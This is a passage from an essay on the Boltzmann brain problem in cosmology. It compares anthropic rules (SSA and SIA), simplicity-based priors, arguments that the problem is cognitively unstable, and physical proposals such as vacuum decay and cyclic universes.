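The doomsday argument is a less artificial example of SSA's extreme confidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out after 200 billion people have lived, and a 90% chance that it will last until 200 trillion have. If all humans are in your reference class, SSA multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, which raises its probability to about 99%. SIA leaves the probability at 10%, because people in the far future don't have your evidence.

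Carlsmith thinks SSA is presumptuous in a worse way than SIA, because its presumptuousness extends to events that have not happened yet. In one case, God has created only you and will toss a fair coin to decide whether to create a million more people in differently colored jackets. Under SSA, you should be nearly certain that the coin will land on the side that creates no one else. In another case, a boulder is rolling toward a puppy, and you have a button that creates a trillion people unlike you. You resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. Under SSA, you should then expect the boulder to swerve, even though your resolution cannot move it.

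SIA has a weaker version of this problem. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room, if the boulder swerves, and you are about to enter such a room yourself either way. Under SIA, you should expect the boulder to roll straight on before you go in. Once you are inside, you should think it has almost certainly swerved, because many more people would then be in your position. Carlsmith accepts this change of mind as a drawback of treating each moment of a person's life as a separate observer.

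Like Lacki, Carlsmith thinks SSA tends to favor solipsism. He adds that it casts doubt on your memories, since your past selves would also belong to the reference class. This weakens SSA's reputation as a defense against Boltzmann brains. On a third theory, the universe contains only one observer, a Boltzmann brain with exactly your evidence. Under SSA with the wide class, your evidence favors this theory over S by 1,000 to 1, so only a low prior can keep it improbable. Under SIA, your evidence favors neither theory over the other.

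The argument for SIA that transfers most directly to Boltzmann brains comes from Stuart Armstrong, as adapted by Carlsmith. God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a fair coin. On heads God kills the nine in blue, and on tails the one in red. A bell then rings to signal to the survivors that the killing is over. If you hear the bell, the probability of heads is 10% under both SSA and SIA. Now suppose God never creates the people who would have died. The probability is still 10% under SIA, but it is 50% under SSA. Carlsmith doubts that it should matter whether those people died before the bell or never lived.

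The same comparison works for S and L. Suppose that S also predicts a billion brains, 1,000 of them duplicates, but that in S every brain sees a flash of light just after it forms. Before any flash, 1,001 observers have your evidence on each theory, so both rules give even odds. You then see no flash, which rules out your being a duplicate in S but not in L, so both rules give 1,001 to 1 for L. Removing the flashing brains from S restores the original model. SIA's odds stay the same, but SSA's change to 999 to 1 for S, even though you already knew you were not one of the removed brains. A critic of SIA has to explain why removing them matters so much.

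Carlsmith concludes that the Presumptuous Philosopher is a "bullet we should consider biting", an unwelcome result that may be worth accepting to keep an otherwise better theory. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, which is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Some philosophers accept that conclusion because they think every theory that avoids it has worse problems.

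He also points out that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you give SIA 90% of your credence and SSA 10%, and simply average the credences they give to L, your credence in L is about 90%. It stays near 90% however many duplicates L contains, so doubt about the rules limits SIA's effect. But you would still think you were probably a Boltzmann brain.

### Larger worlds and infinite ones

Carlsmith concedes that SIA is open to an "epistemic Pascal's mugging". In the original Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh everything else. In the epistemic version, someone proposes an absurd theory with so many copies of you that SIA makes it probable anyway. Carlsmith's examples include a civilization that does nothing but simulate your present experience, and a vast number of hidden realms, overlapping with this one, full of people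 having that same experience.

From these examples, a defender of SIA could argue that it doesn't specifically favor Boltzmann brains, because it favors any theory with many observers who have your evidence, including ordinary observers. Suppose theory R predicts 10,000 ordinary observers with your evidence, in widely separated regions, and no brains. If S, L and R have equal priors, SIA gives R a probability of about 91%, and your credence in being a Boltzmann brain drops to about 9%.

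But the reply works only if the larger world never produces Boltzmann brains. Suppose we add a fourth theory with the same 10,000 regions, each of which later produces 1,000 duplicates, as in L. It contains 10,010,000 observers with your evidence, so SIA strongly favors it, and your credence in being a Boltzmann brain returns to 99.8%. Making a world larger multiplies its ordinary observers and its duplicates alike, so your credence depends on the ratio between them in the largest worlds you take seriously.

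SIA's counting fails when worlds are infinite. If you give any positive prior to a theory that predicts infinitely many observers with your evidence, SIA makes you certain that the world is infinite. But if S and L each repeat without end, both contain infinitely many observers with your evidence, and SIA's formula can't compare them. Indifference also fails within the endless version of L, because you could list its inhabitants with 1,000 duplicates for every ordinary observer, or with 1,000 ordinary observers for every duplicate, and leave no one out either way.

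To get a definite ratio, cosmologists count observers up to some cutoff and find the limit the ratio approaches as the cutoff moves outward. Different cutoffs can give different ratios, and choosing among them is known as the measure problem. For example, the total number of regions in a universe might double every billion years, with each region containing one ordinary observer with your evidence when it is new and 1,000 duplicates 20 billion years later. If you follow a single region through its whole history, duplicates outnumber ordinary observers by 1,000 to 1. If you instead count everyone who has lived in any region up to a given date, ordinary observers outnumber duplicates by about 1,000 to 1, because only about one region in a million is old enough to have produced duplicates.

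Comparing densities of observers instead of totals can reverse which universe SIA favors. Suppose Carroll's universes A and B each repeat forever in cycles. A contains at least one observer with your evidence every 10^18 seconds. In B, duplicates form at a far lower rate, roughly e^(−10^66) per second. SIA favors A, the universe without Boltzmann brains, if density is measured per second, but it favors B if density is measured per cycle, and nothing in SIA determines which measure to use.

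Carlsmith admits that infinite worlds are a problem for SIA and leave its real-world implications unclear. He adds that they are a problem for SSA too, though perhaps a less serious one. If a world contains infinitely many observers in your reference class and only finitely many of them share your evidence, the fraction SSA uses is zero, and you become certain that you don't live in that world.

### Weighting by simplicity instead of counting

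The alternative to counting observers is the universal prior mentioned earlier, which favors simple patterns of experience. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* uses an argument from physics to show why we need a bias of this kind. Suppose you know the laws of physics but start out treating every possible state of the universe as equally likely. Your beliefs then describe a universe at equilibrium, and looking around doesn't help, because recording what you see means overwriting whatever your memory held before. Physics allows this only if you can move the excess entropy somewhere orderly, and your prior gives you no reason to think any orderly place exists. Even with a gigabyte of memory in a known state, your observations could move your beliefs at most a gigabyte's worth of entropy away from equilibrium. That is less than 10^−13 joules per kelvin, too little to justify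 believing in anything as large as a planet.

The universal prior supplies the missing bias. It defines the probability of a sequence as the chance that a general-purpose computer fed random bits will produce output beginning with that sequence. A program k bits long contributes 2^(−k), so sequences that a short program can generate are the most probable. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) applies this prior to Boltzmann brains. In this structured debate, the physicist Markus Müller defends the approach and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen criticizes it.

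Müller replaces the question "Am I a Boltzmann brain?" with "What will I experience next?", whose answer doesn't depend on how many Boltzmann brains the universe contains. A program that generates your orderly past will usually continue in the same way. To generate the same past followed by noise, a program also needs instructions for when the order stops. If those instructions take 20 bits, all the disorderly futures together get about a millionth of the weight of the orderly one.

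McQueen objects that your full state may contain more than you are aware of. In an example from Müller's earlier work, an insect crawls toward the edge of a table, and its nervous system may carry signs of the edge that the insect hasn't noticed. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might likewise carry signs of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller replies that the surroundings of nearly all such brains are random and therefore uncorrelated with anything inside them. But he agrees that his theory still has to explain how someone who knows only the conscious part of their state should make predictions.

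This solution assigns probabilities to experiences rather than observers. Müller supports it with the radical view that you are an abstract pattern that both ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains represent, and that it is a mistake to ask which of them you are. On this view, the physical world is not fundamental. McQueen asks what the probabilities are probabilities *of* if no self persists from one state to the next, and Müller accepts that this needs more work. Someone who believes in an external world could still use the universal prior to form expectations, but would then need another reason to ignore the duplicates who share their evidence.

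The approach also depends on which computer defines simplicity. Any two general-purpose computers assign probabilities that agree to within a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous. For example, you could design a computer on which "and now everything dissolves" takes a single bit to specify. McQueen and Müller describe the standard answer, which is to fix one computer but trust only predictions that hold for every choice of computer. Those predictions mostly concern very long records. A person's record is finite, however, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* acknowledges that a universal prior can distribute its probability in any way over sequences of a given finite length.

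That paper proposes measuring simplicity relative to the information you already have access to. This is reasonable for ordinary learning but less helpful here, because what information you really have about the world is in doubt.

If you accept the universal prior anyway, the initial probabilities of S and L depend on the length of their descriptions. A version of L that takes 10 fewer bits to state than S starts out about 1,000 times more probable, and its billion brains don't change that ratio. You could then be nearly certain of L and still expect the room around you to be there in five seconds.

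## Can anyone reasonably believe a theory on which they are probably a Boltzmann brain?

If you accept both theory L and indifference, you should think you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Carroll argues that nobody could believe this for good reasons, because the belief would discredit the observations that led to it. His argument has five steps.

1. Astronomical observations support a theory such as L.
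2. If L is true, nearly all the observers with your evidence are duplicates.
3. By indifference, anyone who believes L should believe that they are probably a duplicate.
4. A duplicate's memories formed by chance, including its memories of astronomical observations, of the laws of physics and of working out what L predicts.
5. Anyone who believes L should therefore think that they have probably never had any evidence for it.

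Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, a term he credits to the philosopher David Albert. He doesn't claim to have shown they are false, since any evidence against them might have fluctuated into existence too.

He also claims that we should give these theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it, so that no data could make them credible. He finds it unreasonable to give much credence to the idea that we have no right to give much credence to anything. He rejects the whole cosmology, not just the thought that we are Boltzmann brains. If a model predicts mostly Boltzmann brains, he thinks cosmologists should change it or look for a better one.

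### Does a self-undermining theory deserve no credence?

Instability alone does not justify a near-zero prior. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* cites a counterexample from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, the theory that conspirators control all your evidence, including your evidence about them. You could never have good evidence for this theory, yet it might explain your experience well enough to deserve more than a negligible credence.

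Maggiani also reports an objection from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which humanity builds a machine that will create a multitude of deceived minds if its sensors detect a nuclear war. If we must give almost no credence to any world where deceived minds outnumber undeceived ones, we should be almost sure that there will be no nuclear war, or that something will mysteriously stop us from building the machine. SSA has a similar fault in Carlsmith's case of the boulder and the puppy.

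However, instability does lower a theory's probability if we add another premise. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, describe a proof by the philosopher David Wallace that needs no special rule about priors. It assumes that your evidence is probably unreliable if L is true, but that it is probably reliable given everything you have to go on. In the model, the chance that your memories are reliable is 1/1,001 if L is true. Suppose you are 95% confident overall that they are reliable. That figure is an average over all the theories you take seriously, so

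0.95 ≤ P(L) × 1/1,001 + [1 − P(L)] × 1

and your credence in L can't be more than about 5%. But this only works if you are still entitled to trust your memories after seeing the evidence for L, which is what a skeptic would deny. The limit also depends on how much you trust them, so it isn't automatically close to zero.

### A label you can't trust

In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the instability is an illusion. He imagines that you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin. You then look at the label, which seems to read "Labelscramble", the name of a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. Neither believing that you took Labelscramble nor believing that you didn't seems stable. If you took it, you can't trust what you read, so you seem to have no reason to think you took it. If you didn't take it,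 your eyes are fine, so the label is right and you did take it.

Elga's solution is to ask how likely you were to have this visual experience on each hypothesis, and then to update by Bayes's theorem. The answer depends on what you believed before you looked:

- Suppose you were certain that you would seem to see this label only if you had taken Labelscramble. You should now be certain that you took it. Your reason is that the experience was impossible otherwise, and this doesn't require your eyes to be working properly.
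- Suppose there were 50 odd possibilities, such as other hallucinogens, a labeling error or an eye disease, all equally probable beforehand and equally likely to produce the experience. You should now be confident that something odd has happened, but only about 2% confident that it was Labelscramble.
- Suppose Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, whereas a mislabeled bottle always carries the name of a real drug. A readable label is then strong evidence that you did not take Labelscramble.

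In each case you end up with one definite credence, and holding it gives you no reason to abandon it.

Elga treats Boltzmann brains the same way, starting from prior probabilities and updating on all your evidence, including your apparent memories of cosmology. The result depends on whether indifference is true, on the priors, and on how likely your evidence is under each hypothesis, so he doesn't arrive at a single number.

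| Assumptions | What you should mostly believe |
|---|---|
| Indifference is false, and you may be confident that you are human even in a large universe | You are human, and the universe may well be large |
| Indifference is true, and Boltzmann brains have a far wider range of experiences than humans | You are human in a small universe, and the cosmological evidence is misleading |
| Indifference is true, but humans in a small universe would almost never get your evidence | You are the victim of some deception, but you can't tell which |
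| As in the row above, and every other deception makes your evidence far less likely still | You are a Boltzmann brain |

The second row is the result from SSA with the wide reference class, under which your credence in being a Boltzmann brain was about 0.1%. To illustrate the third, suppose an observer in S has only a one-in-a-billion chance of getting your evidence, instead of one in a thousand. L is now about 1,000 times more probable than S. Suppose there are also twenty other deceptions, such as a conspiracy or a psychotic episode, each with a prior of one in 10,000 and a one-in-200 chance of giving you this evidence. Each is then about as probable as L, so your credence in being a Boltzmann brain is only about 5%. Elga thinks the assumptions in the last row are implausible, but says that even they would produce no instability.

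His model assumes a rule like SSA. Under SIA, your credence in being a Boltzmann brain is 99.8%, and it is stable in the same sense. So stability is a weak requirement, because even a wildly implausible credence can meet it.

Elga shows that step 5 of Carroll's argument overlooks the possibility of a reason to believe L that doesn't depend on your memories being accurate. But astronomy would contribute very little to that reason. In the Labelscramble case, you had reliable background knowledge about the bottle before you looked. A duplicate has no such knowledge, so what it should believe depends entirely on its priors, and it is as likely to remember observations that favor S as observations that favor L. Maggiani points out that under SIA, a medieval peasant looking at a cloud would get overwhelming support for Boltzmann-brain cosmologies. Carroll therefore seems right that nobody could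 learn from telescopes that they are probably a Boltzmann brain, even if they could coherently believe it.

### Three claims that can't all be true

Avni (2022), in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, restates the problem as a conflict between three claims about someone who seems to remember strong scientific evidence that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers:

- **Science:** supposing that they are an ordinary observer, they should be confident that Boltzmann brains dominate.
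- **Typicality:** supposing that Boltzmann brains dominate, they should be confident that they are one, and supposing that ordinary observers dominate, they should be confident that they are ordinary.
- **Unreliable:** supposing that they are a Boltzmann brain, they need not be confident that Boltzmann brains dominate, because their memories of the evidence are worthless.

To see the conflict, suppose "confident" means odds of 100 to 1, and assign a weight of 1 to being a Boltzmann brain in a universe where ordinary observers dominate. Typicality and Science then determine the other three weights.

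| | Boltzmann brains dominate | Ordinary observers dominate |
|---|---|---|
| You are a Boltzmann brain | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| You are an ordinary observer | 10,000 | 100 |

The top row shows that, supposing you are a Boltzmann brain, you should be extremely confident that Boltzmann brains dominate. This contradicts Unreliable. Your overall credence in being a Boltzmann brain is about 99%.

Carroll's near-zero prior amounts to rejecting Science. SSA with the wide reference class also rejects it, since even someone who knew they were ordinary would face odds of a million to one against L. Avni objects that rejecting Science would radically revise scientific method. Ordinary evidence can support the hypothesis that the universe will expand forever, for example, which makes it more likely that Boltzmann brains will dominate. It would be strange if scientists could confirm any number of hypotheses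 like this without ever raising the probability of Boltzmann brains.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield agree, and they blame indifference. They prove that if you accept indifference, and if being a Boltzmann brain would make your experiences useless as evidence about cosmology, then no evidence could make it more than 50% probable that Boltzmann brains dominate. This holds even if you suppose that you are an ordinary observer with reliable senses. They consider this absurd, because an ordinary observer should be able to learn about the universe by looking at it.

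They therefore reject Typicality. They assume that before learning any cosmology, you were justified in being confident that you were an ordinary observer. If the odds of your being a Boltzmann brain started at 1 to 100, they would become even only if your evidence were 100 times more likely for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer. They argue that your evidence is less likely for a Boltzmann brain, because a brain that forms at random could have any jumble of experiences. So your evidence can strongly support L without supporting the claim that you are a Boltzmann brain. In the model, you could be nearly certain of L and nearly certain that you are the one ordinary observer among the 1,001 with your evidence.

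This is hard to accept because the duplicates could reason in the same way. Avni quotes Dogramaci's reply from an earlier paper: "I will be right, they will be wrong, and we'll all be rational." The philosopher David Builes defends indifference by arguing that the possibilities it compares belong to the same world. They differ only in which observer you are, so neither can be simpler or explain more than the other.

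Avni also challenges Dogramaci with a series of cases. If scientists will put 90% of people your age into a convincing simulation next year, you should be 90% confident that it will happen to you. If they did it to 90% of people your age last year, you should apparently be 90% confident that you are in the simulation now. The same seems true if they did it at birth, and replacing the simulation with a random fluctuation gives you no new evidence that you have a body. Avni concedes that there may be a principled reason to reject this reasoning at some point in the series, but says Dogramaci has not given one.

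Avni rejects Unreliable. If you are a Boltzmann brain, that might be evidence that there are many of them, even if your memories are worthless. This is true in the model, since only L contains any. But real alternatives to L might contain a few, and Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that one Boltzmann brain is too little evidence to show that nearly all observers like you are Boltzmann brains. Avni's positive argument against Unreliable assumes both Science and Typicality, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts either.

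In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard defends indifference and rejects Science, but thinks a serious skeptical problem remains. Suppose you seem to remember a firm scientific consensus that Boltzmann brains will dominate. Either they will, or the scientists are mistaken, or there is no such consensus and something has badly misled you. If the apparent evidence were as strong as the evidence that there are many galaxies, it might be more reasonable to suspect your own impressions than to think that all of science had gone wrong. You would then have to distrust many of your other beliefs, even if you were confident that you were not a Boltzmann brain. This makes the third row of Elga's table a practical concern. Pittard concedes that the present evidence is too weak to give anyone much reason for such distrust.

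### Giving ordinary observers something duplicates lack

The argument so far has assumed that you and your duplicates have the same evidence. Externalists about evidence, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, deny this. On their view, if you see a table, your evidence includes the fact that there is a table in front of you. A duplicate in empty space only seems to see one, so it has much poorer evidence than you do, even though it can't tell the difference. Your evidence then rules out your being a duplicate. (Dogramaci and Schoenfield are not externalists in this sense. They grant that duplicates share your evidence and reject indifference instead.)

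Under externalism, each theory in the model has only one observer with your evidence. SIA then gives S and L even odds, so it no longer favors Boltzmann brains. SSA with the wide reference class disfavors L more strongly than before, with odds of a million to one against it.

The main objection concerns larger fluctuations. Maggiani notes that a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains would also contain whole solar systems and galaxies that formed by chance, with people living in them. An astronomer in one of these sees real tables and telescopes, but the light entering the telescope did not come from a Big Bang, so the astronomer is wrong about cosmology and the distant past. Externalism might protect your belief in the table, but step 1 of Carroll's argument concerns a belief about cosmology.

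Saad's *Lessons from the Void* instead explores the possibility that the duplicates aren't conscious. On one theory of consciousness, a brain state gives you an experience of a blue triangle only if states of that kind would vary with the presence of blue triangles under suitable conditions. The states of a brain that has just formed in empty space aren't connected to anything in this way, so on this theory it has no experiences. Since you do have experiences, you aren't such a brain.

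Saad recognizes that larger fluctuations bring the problem back. People on a fluctuated planet have the right connections to their surroundings, and he points out that if Boltzmann brains dominate, galaxy-sized fluctuations also outnumber ordinary galaxies. He responds with a more radical theory, on which the distribution of experiences depends on the state of the entire universe in a way that favors simplicity and knowledge. This may exclude the troublesome observers, but it also means that whether you are conscious depends on events far away and in the remote future. Saad admits that the theory needs some fine-tuning of the laws connecting matter and mind.

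### Changing the physics

Physicists have mostly looked for reasons to think that Boltzmann brains will never dominate. Carroll and Kimberly Boddy have examined the possibility that the vacuum decays before they can. A tiny region of space would drop to a lower energy and form a bubble that expands at nearly the speed of light. The space between bubbles also expands, so roughly one bubble must form in each region the size of our observable universe within a period comparable to the universe's present age. Otherwise, undecayed space keeps growing and has room for unlimited numbers of Boltzmann brains. Measurements of the Higgs boson are consistent with a decay rate this high, and even then the chance of a bubble hitting Earth during a century-long life would be only about 10^−8. Such a decay would prevent the problem from arising, but we would still need to know how to reason if the vacuum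 turned out to be stable. We also can't infer that the vacuum will decay just because we want to avoid Boltzmann brains, unless we already have an argument like Carroll's for rejecting them.

The proposal that empty space settles into an unchanging quantum state, in which no brains form, has the same limitation. It also works only if the universe has infinitely many independent quantum states available to it. If the number is finite, the universe will eventually return close to its earlier states, and fluctuations will occur along the way.

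Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, also propose a way to avoid the problem without answering it, in the finite case. If the differences between the universe's possible energies are all whole-number multiples of one tiny unit, its quantum state repeats exactly, and a larger unit makes the cycle shorter. A universe that starts with very low entropy then returns to low entropy far sooner than it would by chance. In their small simulation, entropy stayed near its maximum for most of each cycle, with minor dips and one enormous drop, which they interpret as a Big Crunch followed by a new Big Bang. They estimate that a cycle must last at least about 10^10 years, and that Boltzmann brains would outnumber ordinary observers if it lasted more than about e^(10^66) years. The longest cycle they consider is about e^(10^122) years,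 so the model avoids the problem only if the energy unit is large enough. They say they have no idea why the energies should be spaced this way or why the entropy should start so low.

Maggiani's proposal comes closer to an answer, because it concerns what our evidence supports. He argues that we should treat the standard cosmological model as an effective theory, one that is accurate only within a limited range. Physicists can treat a solid as a continuous material, for example, but not at the scale of atoms. Similarly, observations could support the standard model for the past and the near future without supporting what it implies about times 10^(10^66) years away. A deeper theory would replace it before then, perhaps one in which the vacuum decays, or in which dark energy changes and the universe is torn apart or collapses. You could then accept the standard model without accepting that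 Boltzmann brains dominate, which is another way of rejecting Science.

The comparison with solids is imperfect because we have independent evidence of atoms, whereas the main sign that the standard model fails at remote times is that its predictions would undermine our evidence for it. Declining to apply the model to those times also doesn't tell us what happens then. Maggiani acknowledges that some deeper theories predict Boltzmann brains, and that even if each theory is improbable, it might not be improbable that one of them is true. If neither SSA nor SIA is right, we need a low prior for these theories as a group, and he leaves open how anyone could be justified in assigning one before looking at the universe.
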